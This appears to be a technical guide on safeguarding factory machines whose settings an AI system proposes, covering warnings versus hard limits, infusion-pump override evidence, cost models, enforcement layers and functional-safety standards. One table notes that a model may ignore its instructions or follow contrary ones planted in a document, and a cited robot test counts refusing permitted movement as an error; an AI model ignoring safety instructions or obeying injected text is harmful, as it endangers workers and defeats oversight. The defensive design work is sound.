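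The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them removes a lot of the load. It also suggests applying proposed changes to the previous month's or year's records to see how many alarms would have remained. Before switching on any warnings, a factory can similarly run a month of recorded AI outputs through the new thresholds, count the warnings per operator, and look at the worst ten minutes as well as the average.

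The worst ten minutes matter because many warnings can share one cause. If someone deletes a material from the database, all 40 machines may flag their next output at once. The operator then needs one message about the database, because 40 separate warnings would hide the cause. Priorities also help, as long as designers use the top one sparingly. The guide suggests giving roughly 80% of warnings low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Out of 48 warnings in a shift, two or three would then have high priority.

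### Evidence from hospital infusion pumps

The best measurements of how people respond to limits come from hospitals, where infusion pumps have both soft limits, which users can override, and hard limits, which they cannot.

*Benefits and risks of using smart pumps to reduce medication error rates* (Ohashi, Dalleur and Dykes, 2014) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that smart pumps prevent some errors but not all. Hard limits intercepted most of the errors that the pumps caught. Soft limits were less effective because nurses overrode so many alerts. Some nurses also used the pumps in ways that bypassed the checks.

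*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts over three years in a newborn intensive care unit. The pumps issued 10,168 alerts for doses above a soft maximum. Nurses overrode 8,075 of the alerts (79%) and cancelled or corrected the dose after the other 2,093. Nurses tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times, and the pumps blocked every attempt. Some of those doses were 7 to 29 times the maximum.

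An override can be the right decision, because some of the babies needed unusually high doses, most often of painkillers and sedatives at the end of life. The researchers examined 20 of the hard stops by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The other five may have been nuisance stops, triggered when nurses briefly set a high rate to fill the tubing faster.

The soft limits led to thirteen times as many changes as the hard limits, which is a point in favour of warnings. However, the soft limits were lower, so they also caught many small excesses. A nurse could also cancel an infusion and restart it without the checks. The hard limits stopped fewer doses, but these included the most dangerous ones.

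*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to a direct comparison. It covers drugs that raise blood pressure at five hospitals, before and after they added upper hard limits to the pumps. The rows per 10,000 entries are calculated from the other percentages.

| | Before hard limits | After hard limits |
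|---|---|---|
| Dose entries | 19,377 | 46,303 |
| Entries that triggered an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts that were effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Effective alerts per 10,000 entries | 108 | 149 |
| Other alerts per 10,000 entries | 362 | 251 |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Nurses therefore saw fewer alerts, and a larger share of them prevented an error. The average excess over the soft limit roughly halved, and its standard deviation fell from 380 to 128 percentage points, so the hard limits probably removed mainly the extreme values. The study has no comparison group of hospitals that kept only soft limits, so other changes over the same 14 months could have contributed. If Vadiei and colleagues counted every blocked dose as an effective alert, part of the improvement is automatic, because nobody can override a hard limit.

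The same problem affects a much larger study, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the "good catches", alerts that led someone to change the infusion, but the study counts every hard-limit event as a good catch by definition. The override rate is more useful because it does not depend on that definition. The researchers also work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

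The pumps in the study also issued an alert when a nurse changed the rate by more than a set percentage in one step. These alerts were the most common kind, at about 20 for every 100 infusions, and staff overrode 97.8% of them. An AI system that adjusts a machine all day could set off similar alerts constantly. A limiter that automatically slows such changes may be more useful than an alert.

### What carries over to factories

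Factories should not expect the same percentages, because a 93% override rate depends on where hospitals set their limits, what their patients needed and how the pump's screen worked. The reasons behind the figures are more likely to apply elsewhere.

Badly placed limits produce most of the unnecessary alerts. In the newborn unit, many morphine alerts were for doses only 20% above the soft limit. About a third of all alerts were for doses below a soft minimum, and Melton and colleagues considered these alerts less likely to prevent harm. If a low oven temperature only means that parts need a few more minutes, a factory can log the low reading and keep its warnings for high temperatures.

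Alerts also cluster. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of the unit's alerts. A nurse who has overridden 400 alerts for the same patient is likely to override the next one, even if a misplaced decimal point triggered it. The same could happen in a factory if one machine ran an unusual job with the normal limits still in place.

People bypass a check that doesn't cover their work. About 13% of infusion starts in the newborn unit used a basic mode without dose limits, and nurses said this was because the library didn't include many of the fluids they used. An operator who can't find a new plastic in the materials list may choose a similar one, and the software will then apply the wrong limits to every output. This can happen with hard limits as well as warnings.

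Some errors stay within the limits. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a study of English hospitals, cites a hospital survey by Husch and colleagues that found 37 errors in infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. They estimated that a smart pump on its own would have prevented only one of these errors. An AI system that uses the recipe for the wrong part may likewise propose 212 °C. That is well inside the normal range, so neither a warning nor a hard limit at 220 °C will catch the error.

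The biggest difference is who chose the number. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 knows what dose she intended, so she can recognize the slip as soon as an alert appears. An operator who receives an AI system's proposal for 226 °C may have no figure of their own to compare it with. The pump studies may therefore overestimate how well people would catch an AI system's errors.

### Why people approve too easily

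*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. It gets worse when the suggestion comes with a convincing explanation, which language models can write even for a wrong value. If the AI system proposes 226 °C "because the part is 12 mm thick", the operator may confirm the temperature without measuring the part.

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people who have confirmed hundreds of harmless requests start approving them without reading. In the newborn unit, the share of alerts that nurses overrode rose from 71.4% in 2014 to 76.4% in 2016, although the pump limits had not changed significantly. The researchers thought nurses might have become less sensitive to the alerts, but the increase was small and they wanted more data.

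Confirming warnings without looking is reasonable from the operator's point of view. Suppose 10 of the 16,000 changes in a shift are unsafe, and the software flags all 10 along with 790 safe ones. An operator who confirms everything will be right about almost 99% of the warnings but will let through every unsafe change. Training won't change this habit much while 790 of the 800 warnings are false alarms.

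With fewer warnings, the design of the confirmation starts to matter. An operator can press an OK button without thinking. If the operator has to enter the measured thickness of the part, the software can compare it with the figure the AI system used, and answering carelessly takes more effort than answering honestly. The message should show the recipe and the sensor readings directly, separately from the AI system's explanation. A button that approves all waiting requests at once lets operators skip these checks.

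The software should also record how long each confirmation takes. If operators approve nearly every request within two seconds, they are not measuring anything, and engineers should stop treating the confirmation as a safeguard. Adding a second person to approve the same requests may not fix this, because each may assume that the other has checked. (Whether the person who pressed the button is legally responsible is a separate matter.)

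### How much protection to claim

At sites where a major accident is possible, HSE limits how far a company can rely on an ordinary alarm to reduce the risk. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a company relies on to reduce that risk by a factor of up to 10 is a "highly managed alarm", which needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than other alarms. If the company claims a larger reduction, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system and must meet a stricter standard.

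Most paint ovens are not at major-hazard sites, but the calculation is still useful. A factor of 10 means that the response may fail no more than once in every ten times it is needed. The sensor, the message, the operator and the operator's switch all have to work. If each works 97% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works only about 89% of the time, which is below the 90% target. The chain will fail far more often if the message is one of 800 in a shift.

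### When a warning is the better choice

Warnings are useful when the limit may be wrong. The oven's normal range is too narrow for the occasional thick part, and clamping a correct setting of 226 °C to 220 °C could leave the coating soft. A warning lets the operator check the part and continue. The hard limit at 230 °C still keeps the setpoint out of the range where the material may degrade, although a wrong setting below that limit can spoil a batch.

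Warnings also suit outputs whose effects people can undo. If an AI system changes the speed of an empty conveyor or the order of tomorrow's jobs, an operator who disagrees can change it back with little lost. A milling cut is permanent, so a warning about it has to come before the cut begins. The harm from a bad output has to be weighed against the loss from refusing a good one separately for each parameter.

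The best reason to involve operators is that they often know things that aren't in the software's data. An operator may know that a door seal leaks on cold mornings, so the sensor near it reads low and the rest of the oven is hotter than the reading suggests. No check that relies on that sensor can detect the error. To act on such knowledge when a warning appears, the operator needs an easy way to reject the proposal and record why, as well as a way to accept it.

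Those records can improve the limits. If operators confirm 226 °C for thick parts 30 times and inspectors find all the coatings sound, engineers have grounds to give thick parts their own range and remove that warning. The software has to store the reason and the inspection result with each confirmation, because engineers can't tell from a count alone whether operators read the warning before pressing OK.

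## Choosing a response for each parameter

An AI output can affect dozens of parameters on one machine, and the same response rarely suits all of them. Where people could get hurt, machine safety rules already determine part of the choice. For the rest, a designer can ask six questions about each parameter, then compare costs if more than one response is still possible.

### Why a warning cannot be the main protection against injury

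ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine safety, gives designers three steps in a fixed order. First, they design the hazard out of the machine or at least reduce it. They then guard against what remains, for example with a door that stops the machine when someone opens it. Finally, they tell users about any remaining risk through warnings, instructions and training advice. In a draft of the standard's next edition, ISO (2025) rules out using information as a substitute for safe design or guarding.

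The steps come in this order because features built into a machine tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow a warning. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in an older version of the standard, and Keyence's *3-step Method* lists the same steps for the current edition, from 2010. Some wording may still change, because DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a newer draft that was open for comment until 14 September. The European Union has put the same order into its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

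If an AI system proposes a speed that could burst a grinding wheel, an on-screen warning is not enough, however clear it is, and neither is a rule that trained operators must check every proposal. ISO tells designers to allow for training and skill being less reliable than proven technical measures. The best protection makes the dangerous output impossible to carry out. For example, a pressure-limiting valve, which ISO counts as a design measure, caps the pressure whatever setpoint the AI system proposes.

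Using ordinary validation code to refuse the speed doesn't fully satisfy the rule either, because nobody has shown how reliable that code is. The machine still needs a safety function that stops an overspeeding wheel. The refusal is useful because it means that function isn't the only protection against a bad proposal.

ISO 12100 covers harm to people but not damage to property, so it gives no guidance on an output that can only spoil a batch. Its order of priorities is still a useful check on the designer's choices: safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost.

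### Six questions

Refusal is the default as long as the machine can stay in a safe state. The questions show when a warning or a change to the output can replace refusal.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person be hurt? | Yes | A warning alone is not enough |
| Is the effect reversible? | Yes, at little cost | Warn, or only log the output |
| Is there time for someone to act? | No | Do not rely on a warning |
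| Does moving towards the limit always make things safer? | No | Do not change the output |
| Does the changed output still make the intended part? | No | Do not change the output |
| How sure is the limit? | Not very | Warn if only money is at stake and there is time; otherwise refuse |

If the limit is certain and the answers to both questions about changing the output favor a change, the software can change the output and report the change. When only money is at stake, the designer can choose between warning and refusing by comparing their costs.

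*Can a person be hurt?* The designer should assume that the AI system will produce the worst output it could. ISO requires designers to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. The answer also depends on the machine's guards. A cutter that snaps inside a closed milling machine usually costs only money, but on an open machine it can hit the operator in the face.

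*Is the effect reversible?* *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an AI assistant for PLC programming that becomes stricter as the consequences grow. It gives advice freely and displays code on request. The engineer has to start the compiler, which checks the code, and explicitly confirm the transfer to the PLC, which is the only step that can affect the machine.

A series of small, reversible changes can add up to an irreversible one. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an AI agent for a plant that supplies very dry air. The agent has limits on the size of each change, the total change per hour and the cumulative change, and it must wait between changes. The software also checks whether a person has recently sent a command to the plant, which could stop the agent from undoing an operator's correction. The software logs every command, whether accepted or refused.

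A warning helps only if someone is there with time to act on it. A slow temperature drift may leave an operator 20 minutes to respond during the day, but at 2 a.m. in an empty factory, a warning has the same effect as accepting the output. The software could therefore flag an output during the day but refuse the same output at night. EU law applies similar reasoning to starting machines. If the operator cannot check the danger zone and the machine cannot detect people there, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for anyone in the zone to leave or prevent the start.

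*Does moving towards the limit always make things safer?* In Or's example, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but its view is blocked and it can count on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. In Or's view, blocking the command, modifying it or switching to a fallback would each be acceptable. With the same figures for delay and braking, slowing to 1 metre per second would reduce the distance needed to about 0.76 metres, so the robot could continue its delivery.

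Lowering a value can also make a machine more dangerous. Suppose a hydraulic fixture holds a part during milling, and the AI system proposes a pressure of 80 bar when the limit is 60. Lowering the pressure to 60 bar protects the fixture, but the program may include heavier cuts that need the stronger grip, and the part could come loose. The software should therefore refuse the whole program.

Software that limits a machine often cannot tell whether a changed output will still make the intended part. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from very thin layers. Its safety layer constrains the machine but has no model of how the mirror's layers form, so the researchers judge the finished structure separately. If software shortened a deposition step to fit a time limit, the machine would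 be safe but the layer would be too thin. A change like this needs a model of the process or a test to show that the part still comes out right.

Uncertainty about a limit can justify a warning when a mistake would only waste material, because the operator may have better information than the list. If a mistake could cause a collision, the same uncertainty is a reason to refuse. *JARVIS* (2026), a system in which an AI agent designs, builds and tests circuit boards, follows the stricter rule by forbidding any robot arm movement that depends on an assumed value.

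### Seven parameters

The table applies the questions to a typical milling machine, oven or press. A particular machine may need a different answer.

| Parameter | What decides it | Usual response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis position | A shortened move makes the wrong shape | Refuse the whole program before it starts | For a manual jog, refuse only that move |
| Spindle speed | A burst wheel or tool can injure someone | Refuse, with separate overspeed protection | If the tool is within its rating but the spindle cannot go that fast, lower speed and feed together |
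| Feed | A slower cut usually puts less load on the tool | Reduce it and report the change | Refuse if the tool would rub instead of cutting |
| Temperature | A small excess may suit some parts; a large one ruins the material | Warn, then clamp or refuse, depending on the excess | Switch the heater off if the sensor reading stops |
| Pressure | A sudden release can injure someone | Refuse, with a pressure-limiting valve | Clamp if lower pressure is always safer and still makes the part |
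| Dwell time | Too long and too short can both spoil the part | Warn near the normal range and refuse far outside it | Refuse any shortening of a wait that protects people |
| Missing program step | There is no number to correct | Refuse the whole program before it starts | None |

Feed is the easiest of these to change, but it also has a lower limit. If the feed drops too far while the spindle speed stays the same, each cutting edge removes so little material that it rubs against the surface, and the tool heats up and wears out. A filter that only slows the feed therefore needs to check the cut per tooth at the reduced feed.

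A system needs to respond to suspicious temperature readings as well as high ones. The heating program in *JARVIS* switches its heater off if the heated bed gets too hot, if the reading stops, or if the bed takes too long to warm up, which can be a sign of a loose sensor.

*Dwell time* is how long a machine stays at one point or holds one condition, such as 20 minutes at the curing temperature. If the AI asks for 24 minutes instead, the operator has 20 minutes to decide whether to take the parts out early, so a warning can work. A very large error usually means something else is wrong, such as the units. For example, the G-code command G4 P500 tells a machine running Marlin to wait half a second, because Marlin uses milliseconds for P. Grbl uses seconds, so the same command makes the machine wait more than eight minutes.

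A *missing program step* can be dangerous even when every number in the program is in range. If an AI system writes a milling program with permissible speeds, positions and feeds but leaves out the line that starts the spindle, the machine pushes a stationary cutter into the metal. For machines that feed material to the tool automatically, the European Union requires the tool to reach its normal working condition before it touches the workpiece. Before the run, software can check that the program has the spindle on at each cutting move.

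Refusing the program and naming the missing step is safer than having the software add the missing line. The software would have to guess the speed and direction of rotation, and the omission suggests that other lines may be missing too. After a refusal, the AI system can usually correct the program in one attempt.

### When only money is at stake

Suppose that the software flags outputs that might spoil a batch but cannot hurt anyone. Let *p* be the share of flagged outputs that are truly bad, *c* the share of those that a warned operator catches, *F* the cost of a failure and *R* the cost of refusing a good output. The expected costs per flagged output are:

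warning = p × (1 − c) × F

refusal = (1 − p) × R

Suppose 10% of flagged outputs are bad, the operator catches 70% of those after a warning, a failure costs 50,000 euros and a needless refusal costs 800 euros. Out of 100 flagged outputs, 10 are bad and the operator misses 3, so warnings lead to failures costing 150,000 euros. Refusing all 100 blocks 90 good outputs, which costs 72,000 euros, less than half as much. The two responses would cost the same if a failure cost 24,000 euros, and below that the warning is cheaper.

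The result depends heavily on how many bad outputs the operator catches:

| Bad outputs the operator catches | Cost of warning per flagged output | Failure cost at which warning and refusal break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €5,000 | €7,200 |
| 50% | €2,500 | €14,400 |
| 70% | €1,500 | €24,000 |
| 90% | €500 | €72,000 |

With a failure cost of 50,000 euros, the operator has to catch about 86% of the bad outputs before the warning is cheaper. The 70% is an assumption, and a factory needs its own figure. Override rates from infusion pumps can't supply it, because they cover all alerts, not just those for doses that were wrong.

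The calculation assumes that the operator never rejects a good output, that reading a warning takes no time, and that stopping a bad output is free. Some of these assumptions barely change the result. If stopping a bad output costs 800 euros, whether the software or the operator stops it, the break-even failure cost rises only from 24,000 to 24,800 euros.

Averaging the cost of failures can matter much more. Fifty failures that cost 50,000 euros on average might be 49 that cost 10,000 each and one that costs just over 2 million. A small company might not survive the expensive one, so it has reason to refuse the output even where a warning would cost less on average.

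The share of flagged outputs that are bad is also easy to get wrong. One proposed measure is the *false block rate*, the share of all good outputs that the software interferes with. In the earlier example of 16,000 changes in a shift, the software flagged 790 good outputs and 10 bad ones, so the false block rate is about 5%. That sounds low, but almost 99% of the flagged outputs are good, and the cost comparison should use this second figure.

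With those figures, refusal costs 790 euros per flagged output. A warning costs about 190 euros if the operator catches 70% of the bad outputs, and 625 if the operator ignores every warning. Even an ignored warning is cheaper than a refusal, but only because the software flags so many good outputs. The engineers should move the threshold before they choose a response.

### Combining responses on the oven

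One parameter can have different responses at different values. On the example oven, the software can combine the normal maximum of 220 °C, the hard limit of 230 °C and a maximum correction of 2 °C:

| Proposed setpoint | Response |
|---|---|
| 205 to 220 °C | Accept |
| Above 220 and up to 230 °C | Warn the operator, who can reject the proposal |
| Above 230 and up to 232 °C | Set 230 °C, and report both values to the operator and the AI system |
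| Above 232 °C | Refuse the whole output and keep the previous settings |

The software allows a proposed 226 °C for a thick part but gives a warning. It lowers 231 °C to 230 °C and shows the operator both numbers. It rejects 235 °C and the mistyped 2,050 °C. After lowering a temperature, the software has to check the complete set of values again, because 230 °C may still be too hot for the proposed curing time.

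Clamping the temperature to 230 °C is useful only if the oven still produces a good part at that temperature. If a coating needs exactly the temperature in its recipe, the software should refuse any temperature above 230 °C instead, and the oven then needs one fewer threshold.

*JARVIS* makes a similar distinction when it tests a circuit that filters out a narrow band of frequencies. A limiter keeps the simulator's output within 2 volts of zero, but the test stops if the circuit appears to amplify any signal by more than 3 decibels. This circuit does not amplify anything, so a higher reading means a fault in the board or the wiring, and limiting the reading would hide the fault.

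*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) uses tiers to protect people near a robot. When a person is less than 1 metre away, the robot may move at no more than 30% speed and must reject or reduce faster commands. When the person is less than half a metre away, it must reject the command and stop. Refusing all movement when 30% speed would be enough also counts as an error, called overcompliance. The rules in this test are instructions to a language model, which may not follow them, so a real robot needs a separate safety function to enforce the distances.

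### The case against several tiers

A single hard limit is easier to get right than several thresholds. If 40 ovens each have 12 parameters, one upper limit per parameter means 480 numbers to maintain, and three thresholds per parameter mean 1,440. Any of these numbers can be wrong or go out of date, and thresholds for the same parameter can conflict. If an engineer lowers the hard limit to 218 °C for a new material but forgets to lower the warning threshold from 220 °C, the warning will never appear. ISO requires designers to check that protective measures are compatible with one another and do not create new hazards, and each extra threshold adds to that work.

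A bigger problem is that operators can learn to ignore warnings. If most proposals between 220 and 230 °C are for thick parts that need the heat, the operator gets used to dismissing the warning, and will also dismiss it when the AI system proposes 229 °C for a thin part. Knowing that there is a hard limit at 230 °C gives the operator another reason not to check the proposal. Meanwhile, the designer may still count the warning as a layer of protection, even though the operator ignores it. The European Union also forbids overloading operators with information, which a warning on every parameter could easily do.

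These objections are right that an ignored warning gives no protection, so the hard limit has to be low enough to protect the material even if nobody reads the warnings, as the oven's limit is.

A single limit is still difficult to place. At 220 °C, it blocks every thick part, and someone will probably raise or bypass it, since ISO lists slower production as an incentive to defeat protective measures. At 230 °C, it lets the thin part at 229 °C through without any message. A warning between the two temperatures at least gives an operator who knows the part a chance to object.

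Software can do much of the extra maintenance. It can calculate the 232 °C threshold from the hard limit, so nobody has to enter it, and reject any list in which a warning threshold is above the hard limit. Engineers can leave out the warning tier for any parameter that doesn't need one. For example, an axis that ends at 650 mm can reach 649 mm but not 651 mm, so there is no doubtful range for an operator to judge.

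A factory that uses a warning tier should check whether the warnings change what operators do. If operators approve almost every proposal and inspectors keep finding spoiled parts among the results, the tier has failed. In the cost example with 10% bad outputs, an unread warning costs 5,000 euros per flagged output, while a refusal costs 720 euros.

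## Where to enforce a limit and who may override it

After choosing a limit and a response, engineers have to decide where to enforce the limit. They can enforce a maximum pressure through the AI system's instructions, validation code, a controller setting, a separate safety system, or a valve. The choice determines which faults can defeat the limit and who can change or disable it.

### Five places for one limit

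Suppose the hydraulic fixture from the milling example, which has a limit of 60 bar, may crack above 75 bar, and the AI system again proposes 80 bar.

| Place | Information available | Time to act | What can defeat it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's instructions | The request and any documents supplied with it | Seconds to minutes, while the model writes its output | The model ignores the instruction, or follows a contrary one in a document | Anyone who can edit the instructions |
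| Validation code | The whole output, the part and the recipe | Milliseconds for a number, longer for a simulation | A value that reaches the machine by another route | Software developers |
| Controller | Every setpoint and the measured pressure | Milliseconds | A sensor that reads low, or a stuck valve | Control engineers, and any software that can write settings |
| Separate safety system | Its own pressure sensor | Typically tenths of a second, including the time to stop the pump | A fault in its sensor, or someone bridging its contacts | Authorised safety engineers, who then retest it |
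| Relief valve | Only the pressure at its inlet | Typically a fraction of a second | Corrosion, a blockage, or an opening too small for the pump's flow | A technician with tools |

The checks lower in the table use less information about the job but depend on less equipment. The relief valve would let 60 bar reach a thin-walled part that bends at 40 bar, but it would still work even if every computer in the factory had crashed.

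Validation code can only check commands that pass through it. If an operator types 80 bar at the machine's own panel, the number bypasses that code, so engineers should repeat any important limit in the controller.

The thresholds should rise from one layer to the next. On the fixture, the safety system could act at 65 bar and the relief valve could open at 70. If every layer acted at 60 bar, an ordinary fluctuation of 2 bar would stop the machine. When the safety system stops the pump, it also has to stop the spindle, because the part could come loose if the pressure falls.

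An instruction to the AI system is the weakest of the five. It isn't a hard limit, because the model can override it simply by not following it. It is still worth writing because it can reduce the number of refusals.

Language models are also too slow for the fastest checks. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys research on language models in control systems and recommends using the model as a supervisor that adjusts goals every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. If the model fails to answer, the controller keeps using the last values it received.

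In this design, a wrong output from the model is a disturbance that the controller has to compensate for. The machine stays near its intended state only if the error is bounded. A language model's errors have no built-in bound, since it can write 2,050 as easily as 205, but validation code can add one. If the code accepts oven setpoints only from 150 to 230 °C, the error in an accepted setpoint cannot exceed 80 °C. Du and Chan call their stability argument a template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal proofs as the field's main open problem.

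Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no single check can be enough because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Before the robot moves, software can reject a visit planned for rest hours. Finding out that one room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information about the building, and the safety of the robot's movement can only be checked while it moves. Checks on a milling machine have the same three stages: the program's commands, whether the right part is in the fixture, and the cut as it proceeds.

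This position paper argues for three checks, which could all run in one component, but it reports no experiment. Because the checks look for different problems, they do not back each other up. If each does its own job in 99% of runs, the most that can be guaranteed is that all three do so together in at least 97%.

### Faults that defeat two checks at once

Two checks on the same temperature can back each other up, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each check fails on 1 in every 100 occasions when it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both checks fail together about once in 10,000 occasions. If a tenth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about once in 900. Engineers call failures from a shared cause *common-cause failures*, and here they account for more than 90% of the double failures.

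The most obvious reason for the AI system and the filter to fail together is a shared sensor. If a loose sensor in the oven gives both a wrong reading, a third check that uses the same reading won't catch the error.

A second sensor helps, but its position matters, because two sensors next to a leaking door seal will both read low on a cold morning. Software can compare the two readings. If both sensors measure the same spot and each is accurate to within 3 °C, a difference of more than 6 °C means at least one is faulty. The comparison doesn't show which one, so the software should use the higher reading until someone has checked both sensors.

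Shared data can be as harmful as a shared sensor. If the validation code and the controller load their limits from the same file, and someone types 600 bar instead of 60, both will accept 80 bar. Two checks may also depend on the same power supply or relay, so the oven's cut-out needs its own way to disconnect the heater.

Using one AI model to check another has a similar weakness. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of AI models that predict the results of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared data and internal representations can make the model that acts and the model that evaluates fail together. If both models learned a number from the same misprinted manual, their agreement is no evidence that the number is right.

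### How much risk a safety function removes

The oven's cut-out performs a *safety function*, an action meant to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazard arises. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act less than once a year, SIL 1 reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Each higher level raises that range tenfold, reaching 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants.

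Machine builders often use ISO 13849-1 instead, which has performance levels from *a* to *e*. Level *d* requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. The edition matters when a supplier quotes these standards. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping systems compliant as they change, cites the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1.

Suppose that, without its cut-out, the oven would overheat dangerously 0.5 times a year. Bad setpoints from the AI system cause 0.4 of these events, and other faults, such as a welded relay, cause 0.1. The company will accept one such event in 1,000 years:

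required risk reduction = 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500

The cut-out may therefore fail no more than once in every 500 times the oven needs it, which falls within SIL 2. Reaching that figure depends on testing, because a cut-out can be broken for months before anyone needs it. For a simple device, the average probability of failure is roughly:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.004 a year and technicians test the device annually, the probability that it fails when needed is 0.002, or 1 in 500. If they test it every three years, the probability is 0.006, or about 1 in 167. The oven would then overheat about once in 333 years, three times as often as the company accepted. The device would still be within the SIL 2 range, so a SIL label alone does not show that the risk is low enough.

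Validation code that blocks nine out of ten bad outputs has no effect on a welded relay. With the code in place, dangerous events fall to 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 a year, so the cut-out still has to reduce the risk by a factor of 140, which is SIL 2. Engineers who assume the code prevents nine out of ten of all dangerous events would wrongly lower the required reduction from 500 to 50 and choose a cheaper SIL 1 cut-out.

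The "nine out of ten" also needs evidence that an ordinary validation layer doesn't have. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but a software mistake is a *systematic failure*, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the code reads Fahrenheit as Celsius, it will fail on every Fahrenheit value. Safety standards therefore require both a failure rate and a controlled development process with documented requirements, reviews and tests. Validation code usually runs on a general-purpose computer, and its developers may change it every week.

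IEC 61511 lets a plant claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an ordinary control system, provided the system is sufficiently independent of the fault it protects against. Until someone shows that the validation code meets that condition, the calculation should give it a factor of 1. The code is still valuable because it prevents spoiled batches and makes the cut-out act less often.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

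A company might also use AI inside the safety function itself, for example to recognise a person near a robot. The main document on this is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment (such as the oven's cut-out), and AI that helps to design safety functions.

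According to an ISO/IEC report, mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. One difficulty is that a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from a specification reviewers can check. Another is that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The report gives no method for AI that produces safety information for users, so it won't help a designer justify an AI-written warning.

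*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the TR 5469 scheme, which sorts AI systems by how they are used and by how well existing methods can verify them. The six usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it. The scheme also has three technology classes. Existing methods are enough to develop and review class I systems, only partly enough for class II, and not enough for class III.

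Level D is the practical target for most AI systems that propose machine settings. Existing protective measures still apply at that level, and developers may update the AI while it is in use. But the AI must be unable to affect the safety function, so a system that can change the cut-out's settings over the network does not belong in level D.

A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is still in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that existing safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will give examples.

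ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still describes TS 22440 as a committee draft, so a supplier who claims compliance with it is referring to a text that may change. TR 5469 is already in national use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adopts it unchanged, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the German edition.

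Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, warn against leaving those decisions to language models, and recommend failsafes for when the AI goes wrong. The guidance is not regulation, and it does not replace the reliability calculation for a safety function.

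### Safeguards that people switch off

These calculations assume that the safeguard is switched on. An often-cited figure is that about 37% of safeguards on German metalworking machines have been defeated, for example by bridging a switch or removing a guard. It comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's accident insurers.

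The 37% is an estimate from 940 questionnaire respondents and includes safeguards that workers defeat only temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third. Apfeld and colleagues also collected details of 202 cases through a separate questionnaire, but inspectors filled it in only after finding or hearing about a defeated safeguard, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is. Of the machines in those cases, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so the problem is not limited to old machines.

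DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey by the insurers, with 839 respondents between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. For wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6%. These figures count machines and the older one counts safeguards, so comparing them can't show whether defeating has become more or less common. The insurers also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted people already interested in the subject. Still, there is little better evidence, as IFA, the insurers' research institute, describes the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation so far.

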